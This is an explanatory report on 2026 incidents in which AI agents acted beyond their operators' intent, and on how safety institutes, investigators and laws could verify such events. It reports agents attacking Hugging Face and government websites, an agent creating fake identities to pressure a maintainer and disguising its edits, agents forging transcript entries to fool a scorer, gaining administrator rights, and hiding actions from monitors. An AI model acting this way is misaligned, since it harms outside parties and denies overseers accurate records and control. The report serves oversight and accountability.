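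OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical counterparts. He accepted that OpenAI should have told people much sooner. It is less clear when OpenAI found the breach, but his explanation implies that the company knew for some time before sending the email.

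Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Services Australia apparently had not noticed the Medicare breach, even though Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated". He agreed with a suggestion that it "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency. Hugging Face, however, had noticed its intruders before OpenAI did. Victims can therefore sometimes give an independent account of an incident, but not reliably.

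OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations even when it has incomplete information. It also monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if they interact with the internet in ways they shouldn't. Kwon told the inquiry that this had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, the week before the hearing. If OpenAI keeps notifying organisations that quickly, the long gap in the Medicare case may be unusual.

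Neither institute seems to have commented publicly on the Medicare breach. Narayan raised it at a London press conference on 12 October, but he relied on the Australian government's account. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* quotes him as saying that "the Australian government has said" no personal medical records were known to have been accessed. He then said he thought Britain's defences would probably be breached too.

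Orr told the same inquiry that Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said. This is closer to a strict denial than anything either institute said about a company in 2026, because Orr named the records Anthropic had examined and the kind of event it had looked for. But he was speaking for the developer, and Anthropic's earlier search had missed the January incident, so his answer is decent but not conclusive evidence.

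### OpenAI's notices to other organisations

By the time of the Sydney hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents (agents that had acted in ways their users did not intend). The number of separate incidents could be much smaller, since one agent can contact many organisations in a single run. The number could also grow, because OpenAI was still using its models to review about 50 petabytes of data. The review used around 7,000 dedicated GPUs (the chips that run AI models) and cost more than $500,000 a day.

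At that rate, OpenAI would spend the equivalent of CAISI's $10 million annual appropriation in 20 days and the British institute's yearly budget in about six months. Neither institute could afford to repeat the search, even if OpenAI handed over all the data. An institute could still check a sample or examine the records of one incident in depth, but it would have to trust the company's account of everything it hadn't checked.

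On 13 October, OpenAI told MPs in London that its search might turn up more incidents, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), which quotes the company as saying "I cannot assure the committee". *AI adoption, safety and governance* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's European policy head, as a witness at the hearing, alongside counterparts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. De Zoete, the director of UK AISI, was due to appear an hour later, so the MPs had a chance to ask the institute about the companies' incidents the same afternoon.

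Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in 2026, according to TechRadar's list. Neither institute appears to have commented on those incidents, and it is unclear when the companies first knew about them. Meta had no announced testing agreement with CAISI, so CAISI had no obvious way to learn of Meta's incident early.

### The UK institute's own incident

UK AISI had far more information when its own agents misbehaved. In July, it conducted 122 runs with seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

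On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had opened a malicious pull request (a proposed change to somebody else's code) on a real open-source project. The institute declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

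Over the following days, staff checked all the runs, first with automated scans of the transcripts and then by expert review. They found that, in the most serious sequence, the agent had researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities, which it used to press a real maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

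The agent also sent messages and files through an online file-transfer service in an attempt to get the recipients, or their AI coding tools, to run what it had sent. It planted hidden instructions for other automated systems to pick up. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

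The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, according to Cyber Daily. It had told GitHub first and contacted other affected parties. It found no evidence of real-world harm but called the event "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", Out-Law News reported.

AISI blamed itself for much of this. It had been too slow to reconsider giving agents open internet access as models improved. It had not told the agents not to use that access against people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and its security team caught the traffic afterwards through general monitoring. If the agent had not needed Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

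The event probably meets the definition of loss of control used here. Nobody had authorised the actions, which went on for up to three days before the institute noticed. The attempts failed, but they were arguably still consequential, because strangers had to deal with deceptive messages and malicious code, and GitHub had to help clean up after the agents. The agents did not escape their sandbox, but the definition doesn't require that.

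However, UK AISI was running non-public versions of the models itself, so this was not an internal incident at an AI company. A forecasting question about whether "an AI developer" lost control of a model should not resolve Yes on this event unless the criteria also cover outside testers.

The institute had complete records, but wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Transcripts are good evidence of what an agent did but much weaker evidence of what it believed. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report as describing activity aimed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The words "in practice" matter because the agents may have thought they were still in a fictional exercise.

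#### Which agent created the fake identities

Reuters reported that the institute had not said which agent created the fake identities, and that Anthropic confirmed the agent was its own. Country News also ran the story, under the title *openai anthropic ai agents implicated in new breaches*.

Reuters was right that the institute's blog post attributes the fake identities only to "an agent". But the same post makes it fairly easy to work out which model was responsible. The institute wrote that the 19 actions arose primarily from "a single sustained line of activity by one agent (Mythos 5)". GPT-5.6 Sol took only two actions, both in one run, so it probably did not carry out the long campaign against the maintainer. iTnews also named Mythos 5 as the model that had targeted real developers.

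The institute supplied nearly all the evidence, but only Anthropic stated explicitly, in a single quotable sentence, who made the fake identities. This may just be an accident of drafting, since the institute's post prominently named both models and their makers.

### What governments added

#### Washington's response

There was a White House briefing on the Hugging Face attack, and the FBI declined to comment on it. The briefing shows that officials had an account of the attack, but not that they had checked OpenAI's logs. The FBI's refusal shows even less, because the bureau might well decline to discuss an intrusion whether or not it had opened a case.

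CAISI's silence is hard to interpret for a different reason. In June, before any of the summer's disclosures, officials told it to stop publishing model assessments. The instruction may not have covered incident reports, but after receiving it, CAISI was unlikely to volunteer an awkward statement about OpenAI.

#### The British ministerial statement

The British government gave its fullest account of the incidents on 7 September, in written statement HCWS314 to Parliament. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described several cases over the summer in which agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, citing reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI.

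In his statement, Narayan described an agent that exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment, and hundreds of agents that coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. He presented these as things agents had done "across the reported incidents", and did not claim that British officials had seen the companies' logs or interviewed their staff. He did mention an investigation and its published results for UK AISI's own incident.

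Two other passages might suggest separate checks. In one, Narayan wrote that the affected organisations had met the cybersecurity standards in their jurisdictions, which is a claim about the victims, not the developers. He gave no source. Officials may have asked the victims or their regulators, or the developers may have passed the information on.

He also wrote that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". That is the government's own judgement, and the National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice he cited, is well placed to make it. But officials could have reached it without the original records, by comparing the companies' reports with standard advice.

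The minister sounded more certain than his own institute on one point. He wrote that some models that had been told they were in a simulation kept believing it even when they were on the live internet. If he meant the companies' cases, he was repeating a claim about a model's beliefs without saying how he could check it. If he meant UK AISI's case, the institute had said it could not yet be sure.

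HCWS314 therefore relies on company accounts for the company incidents and on the institute's records for its own. That conclusion could be wrong if officials examined company records without saying so. The statement is still slightly better evidence than a press release that repeats the company's account, because ministers are expected to correct the record if they mislead Parliament. If UK AISI had known that OpenAI's version was false, Narayan would probably have worded the statement more carefully. However, the statement does not corroborate that version.

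Narayan wrote that all the incidents had arisen in testing or development environments, and he discussed only those that people had already reported. Three days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare breach, which had happened in June. The British government gave no sign that it knew about this breach when it issued the statement.

#### Later statements by British officials

On 13 October, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside the agency, with some of its experts supplied by UK AISI. Constantin writes that McCallum wanted the centre to give government "a single version of the truth", so that departments would not offer competing views. If the centre takes up incidents at AI companies, ministers may get a better-informed account, but UK AISI may say less to the public on its own. Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act protects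 security bodies, including MI5, so material the centre produced would be very hard to obtain.

On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of senior MPs passages from a letter he had just received from UK AISI. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the letter's warning, made with considerable uncertainty, that people's ability to supervise AI might not keep up with its progress. The passages concern future risk and mention no incident at a company. The reading shows that a prime minister can quickly make the institute's private advice public.

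Burnham was more specific about an attack on one of his own departments, the Department for Work and Pensions. He told the MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that whoever attacked it had used AI tools. The government made that judgement within days, while it was still investigating, because the attack had hit its own systems. He did not suggest that a developer had lost control of a model.

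### The science committee's letter

In a letter to Narayan dated 4 September, Onwurah asked about several of the gaps in the public record. She asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether he thought them adequate. She also asked how confident the government was in developers' own safety evaluations and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

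No reply appears to have been published. HCWS314 came three days after the letter and covers some of the same subjects, such as the lessons of the incidents for British security policy. In it, Narayan wrote that he would consider whether to clarify or strengthen protections for autonomous systems. He did not list a duty on developers to report incidents or say whether the existing requirements were adequate.

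On 23 September, Narayan (2026) replied to a letter about AI regulation that Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, had sent him on 16 September. This is not the missing reply, though it is easy to mistake for it. Narayan wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and did not mention incident reporting.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later answered part of Onwurah's question in its November report. It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that incidents will be disclosed, or that action will follow when the public and company assessments of safety differ. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the evidence behind the report, which included testimony that reporting arrangements were fragmented. Whatever Narayan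 may have told Onwurah in private, AI developers in Britain had no general duty to report incidents when the committee published its report.

### How many cases an institute confirmed or denied

The table lists the main cases. "Operator" means whoever was running the agents. CAISI has no column because it does not appear to have commented publicly on any of them. There also seems to be no public record of when any developer told either institute about its incident.

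| Case | When it happened | When the operator found it | Who reported it | UK AISI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | Hugging Face, 16 July (intrusion); OpenAI, 21 July (its agents' role) | Cited as reported by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Probably late July | Anthropic, 30 July | Cited as reported by Anthropic |
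| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic, September | None known |
| OpenAI, Medicare and other Australian sites | Medicare: June | Unclear | OpenAI to Services Australia, 10 September | None known |
| OpenAI, New South Wales government | The week before the Sydney hearing | Within 48 hours | OpenAI to the state government | None known |
| Anthropic, government and other systems | Visa applications: May and August | Unclear | Anthropic and the White House, October | None known |
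| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Meta | None known |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Google | None known |
| UK AISI's cyber evaluation | 25–28 July | 28 July | UK AISI, 4 August | Full account from its own records |

In the eight company cases, neither institute was the first to confirm an incident, and neither corroborated or denied one. On a generous reading, UK AISI partially corroborated two. The cheating it found when testing GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, and its own trouble with Mythos 5 made it easier to believe that the model had published a malicious package during an Anthropic evaluation. But in both cases the institute learned only how the model could behave, which did not establish what had happened at the company.

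In its account of its own incident, UK AISI publicly described what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had done, apparently before either company did. This would technically count as a first confirmation if the location of the incident were ignored. But UK AISI was reporting on itself and held all the evidence, so the case shows little about whether it would do the same for an incident at OpenAI.

The count of zero first confirmations is fairly certain, because such a statement would be public by definition and would have made headlines. The count of zero corroborations is less certain, because an official could have told a committee in passing that the institute had looked at a company's logs, for example in de Zoete's evidence on 13 October, and the press might not have thought it worth reporting.

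The table contains only incidents that somebody disclosed, so these numbers don't show what share of all incidents an institute confirms. It leaves out any that companies have kept quiet or not yet found. Former employees told the business committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by the time of the Sydney hearing, and the table names only a few of them.

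## Investigators and regulators who can see incident records

Three researchers at two American nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the most thorough outside check of a 2026 incident at an AI company. They read OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. They had no legal powers, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They still established much that model testing could not have shown.

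### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July, nine days after tracing the attack to its own agents, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, and whether they tried to hide it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

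The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, including their written reasoning.

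The researchers received most of those transcripts only on their last visit. For the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three to an agent. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the original set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

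OpenAI responded by supplying 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, using a simple search term that the researchers could inspect. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six more, which left one unmatched. If agents outside the new set had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have included at most one of theirs less than 4% of the time. The researchers' estimate that they had the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity is therefore reasonable.

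OpenAI searched for relevant transcripts in a sensible way but missed the other 70%, and nobody has suggested that it was hiding them. An institute that accepted a company's first batch of logs could easily miss as much, and would then have no sound basis for denying that an incident occurred. The researchers caught the gap because they could compare the transcripts with the message board. If a lone agent had left no messages, they would have needed another record for comparison, such as network logs.

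### What the investigators confirmed and what they could not check

Wijk and colleagues confirmed from the records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions limited the agents to exploiting one specified weakness in their assigned target, and many recognised that they were not allowed to attack Hugging Face. The transcripts also supported Hugging Face's statement that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

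This corroborates a loss-of-control event but was not the first confirmation, because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role five weeks earlier. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not set out to check it.

The researchers' agreement excluded several things that a government would want to know, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems and whether its repairs were adequate. It also excluded any attacks on unrelated targets and what the agents did after 13 July, when they broke further into OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, but they managed most of their task without it.

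A harder problem was that the agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. The researchers found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were all small and obvious tests, but a cleverer forgery would have been harder to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had deleted much, but could not rule it out. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

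There was also so much text that the researchers had to give most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They checked its work where they could and found errors. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. An institute could use another company's model instead if the developer allowed its logs to leave the company.

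According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the company's key findings. This is a reason to trust OpenAI's account somewhat more, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser, so its validation is not equivalent to an independent public finding.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could redact anything in the METR and Redwood report that was not already public. In return, the researchers could describe the terms of their access and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without explanation. They reported no important removals beyond those noted in the text. One noted redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, which would matter for understanding why the attack happened.

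The researchers went through several rounds of comments and redactions between 2 and 24 August, and published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Geoffrey Irving described the same pressure at UK AISI, which suggests that it comes from depending on voluntary access rather than from being part of a government.

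A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after an American air crash, and thought legislators should consider requiring it for severe incidents. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the investigation still produced a detailed and often embarrassing account within seven weeks of the attack. Neither government institute has published its own findings on the event.

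### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, whether or not an incident has occurred. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to admit them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has so far gone further. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can still ask for redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the redactions. These terms apply only to the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators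 in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR also has an agreement to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. In late November, METR's list of publications did not include a report on the incidents.

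Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The break-ins had still happened as reported, so an institute could safely have confirmed them in August, but it would have been wise not to confirm any account of the models' motives.

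OpenAI started with a smaller exercise, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack its system for monitoring internal agents from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system* reports that the researchers found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The finding also weakens any future assurance from OpenAI that its monitors detected nothing before the fix. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in which the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

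On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess, among other claims, that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", meaning that they have not covertly worked against the company's intentions. If Apollo examines the records and endorses that claim, its endorsement will be the closest anyone has come to an independent denial. It would still not rule out every loss of control, because an agent can do serious damage without trying to subvert its developer. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

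Apollo's publication terms are stricter than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. So if an engineer mentioned an escaped agent in passing, Apollo could not immediately publish the remark, but it could disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm it.

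In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators lack employee-level access.

### How companies can limit or end the access

The evaluators have no right to be inside the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. A company can also end the evaluators' access by letting an agreement lapse. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents can be extended only if both sides consent, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Apollo's time at OpenAI ends after four months.

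Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group and Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should hold the role while doing other significant business with the company. METR avoids direct payment, but a security consultant told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people can examine only a small part of what happens at a large AI company.

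Even generous access terms can leave gaps in what an investigator publishes. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that some key findings were redacted from METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redactions concerned research progress, not an incident, and Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for them. But they show that METR's published reports can lack evidence readers would need to check its conclusions.

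Staff may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make interviews much less useful.

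These arrangements still have some value. A company that expelled METR soon after an incident would attract suspicion, and METR would probably be free to tell people that it had lost access. METR has also tried to reduce companies' control over what it publishes. The companies that participated in its industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the publication, though METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. That report documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

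### Legal duties to report incidents

A reporting law can help regulators learn about incidents that a company would prefer not to mention. California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's definitions. In the European Union, the AI Act requires reports from developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice provides the details. Britain has only a bill and the government's October 2026 plans to amend it.

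| Law | What counts as an incident | Purely internal events | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Loss of control, or tampering with or theft of model weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Covered | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
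| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | Covered on the same reasoning | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar confidentiality; no general duty to publish individual reports |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights duties. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Doubtful for a model that never reaches the market | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish; confidentiality rules protect trade secrets |
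| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Significant incidents affecting the systems of regulated services; ministers plan to cover serious AI incidents and near misses | No clear duty on AI developers | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full one | The sector's regulator, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre | Existing rules allow a public warning where it would help handle or prevent an incident |

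California's law clearly covers incidents inside AI companies, because the reporting form must state whether an incident involved internal use of a model. But loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and "catastrophic risk" refers to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the incidents of 2026 fell far short of that.

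The provision on deception could cover more. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in tests meant to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their transcripts, and their test was supposed to measure hacking, not deception, so a regulator could argue that the provision applies. OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted to fool a scorer, not the company's monitors, and that small tests of a forgery technique don't demonstrate a catastrophic risk. No court seems to have decided the point.

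The Australian Medicare breach would be even harder to fit under California's law. Nobody was hurt, the data were not sensitive, and nothing public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The law therefore seems to have set no deadline for disclosing the breach, and the disclosure was one of the slowest of the year.

The EU code has a lower threshold for cyber incidents. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI is a signatory and concluded on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a report would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act excludes research and testing on models before they go on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, and that strengthens the case for a report. A similar attack by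 unreleased models alone could fall outside the law.

The British bill would instead put the reporting duty on the victim. It covers services such as energy, water, data centres and managed IT. If an AI agent broke into a water company, the company would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not. Critics made the same objection to the October plans. A duty on victims also works only if they notice the incident, and Services Australia apparently did not in the Medicare case.

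### Whether the institutes would receive these reports

None of the four schemes names UK AISI or CAISI as a recipient. California comes closest to including CAISI. Its Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may pass reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. They could send a report to CAISI, to another agency such as the FBI, or to no one. The law also lets California accept a federal reporting system in place of its own if the standards are equivalent, so Congress could in principle have developers report to CAISI instead.

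The EU can exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have a suitable agreement with it. Neither institute is a regulator, which may prevent them from receiving information this way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would get a copy of each report under the bill and could ask UK AISI for technical help. If the new National Agentic Security Unit takes over investigations of rogue agents, it might be a more natural recipient of incident records than UK AISI, though it is unclear whether it will have any power to demand them.

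Receiving a report also wouldn't show an institute whether it was true. On the Californian form, a company gives a date, a short plain description and the reasons the event qualifies, so the institute would learn only what the company claimed. The European Commission has stronger powers. It can require documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and appoint independent experts to help. These powers are for enforcing the AI Act, but an investigator could use them to check an incident report.

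### Changes that would let an institute confirm an event

A duty to report to the institute would require developers to disclose consequential unauthorised actions even when nobody was hurt. NIST's definition of a "control incident" would be a reasonable starting point, with a higher threshold for incidents that the operator caught at once. Anthropic has proposed a federal rule requiring developers to report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

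The main drawback is that companies might become less candid. If the deadline runs from discovery, a developer has a reason not to search its old transcripts thoroughly, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI found many of their 2026 incidents. A low reporting threshold could also send a small institute more minor reports than it can handle. Legislators could reduce both problems by protecting companies from penalties for incidents they find and report themselves, and by allowing brief monthly summaries of the minor ones.

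After an incident report, the institute would need the power to order the developer to keep its logs, transcripts and the exact version of the model, and to let investigators read the records and interview staff. This would help verification more than the power to access models that the Commons business committee has discussed. Investigators would also need to choose their own sample, since OpenAI's first selection contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

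The objection to sharing incident records is security. Records of a successful attack may contain working exploits, and each extra reader adds another way for them to leak. AI companies also worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. The evaluator METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI addressed these concerns in its July pilot by escorting the evaluators and keeping their computers on the premises. An institute could accept similar rules, as long as the company did not also decide which files the institute could open.

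The institute needs a legal right to publish a short finding that states that an event happened, when it happened, which company's model was involved and what the institute checked. In the United States, Congress would have to authorise this expressly, because the Trade Secrets Act, and possibly the technology transfer statute, would otherwise prevent publication. Britain would need a similar provision to override duties of confidence. The company could ask the institute to remove exploits and trade secrets, but not the fact that the event happened.

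Companies might respond by telling the government less, as the judges feared in the nuclear power case. Air accident investigation offers a partial remedy. The NTSB can compel testimony and records, and it publishes its conclusions, but American law generally keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents would give company lawyers one less reason to limit what engineers tell investigators. Companies would still face embarrassment, and victims might lose useful evidence unless they could still obtain the underlying records.

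**Protection from political control over publication.** CAISI could have all these powers and still publish nothing if the White House told it to stop. A fixed term for the director and a statutory deadline for releasing findings would make publication harder to block. But the government would lose some control over sensitive announcements, perhaps while officials were still looking for other victims. The law could let a minister or cabinet secretary delay a finding for a limited time and require them to tell a legislative committee why.

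These changes need money, but a single case takes relatively little. METR and Redwood needed three investigators and received $400,000 worth of model use, which equals 4% of CAISI's annual appropriation.

Britain has an additional problem, because the companies it most needs to investigate keep most of their staff and records in the United States. Parliament could require cooperation as a condition of selling AI services in Britain, and a company might comply or might withhold its newest models from the British market. The American government has also shown that it is willing to intervene between American developers and the UK institute. A British power to inspect records of an incident at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably work best if the American government had agreed to it in advance.

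## How to read an institute's statement or silence in a forecasting question

Several existing forecasting questions about AI loss of control could be resolved using a government's statement. The questions below don't name UK AISI or CAISI, so whoever resolves them would have to decide whether an institute fits the general wording.

### Existing questions

One of the closest examples is *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, a question on Manifold, where people trade with play money. It is about whether a deployed AI system will, by the end of 2045, get into something like a power grid's controls without being told to. Traders put the chance at 61%. A yes resolution requires an "official report" by a government, a regulator, the police, a security agency or an international body, or major press coverage of such a body's findings. At least one government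 or international body must also have called the event a serious breach.

Both institutes belong to national governments, so a report from either should qualify. A refusal to comment would not count, because it is not a report. If nobody has documented a qualifying case by the deadline, the market resolves No, regardless of what happened inside the companies.

The wording does not require the government to have checked anything. If an AI agent got into a water company's controls and a minister repeated the developer's press release in an official report, the market could resolve Yes based only on the developer's claim. That is fine for a reader who just wants to know whether the event happened, but it doesn't show that a government verified it.

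A page on an international organisation's website may not be an official report either. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the July attack, but software generated the summary, and the page carries a notice not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its members.

Traders on Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* put a 25% chance on an incident in 2026 that causes more than $100 million in damage. The market accepts incident databases, regulatory filings, court documents and "credible news reporting from major outlets" as sources. An institute's statement would probably reach the market through the news. It could help establish that the operators had lost control, but someone would still have to estimate the damage.

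Other markets leave more to the judgment of the person resolving them. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* asks whether an AI system will copy itself onto 50 or more devices "according to credible sources", which would presumably include either institute. The creator of Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* wanted "official confirmation that AI was directly involved". The creator of Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* will count an incident they hear about privately, provided they are "legally allowed to use that information". A tip from an institute's tester could fail that condition, because the tester might have no right to share the information.

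The Manifold question *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* resolves Yes only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack and believes someone stole its model weights. If UK AISI announced such a theft and the company refused to comment, the market would not resolve Yes.

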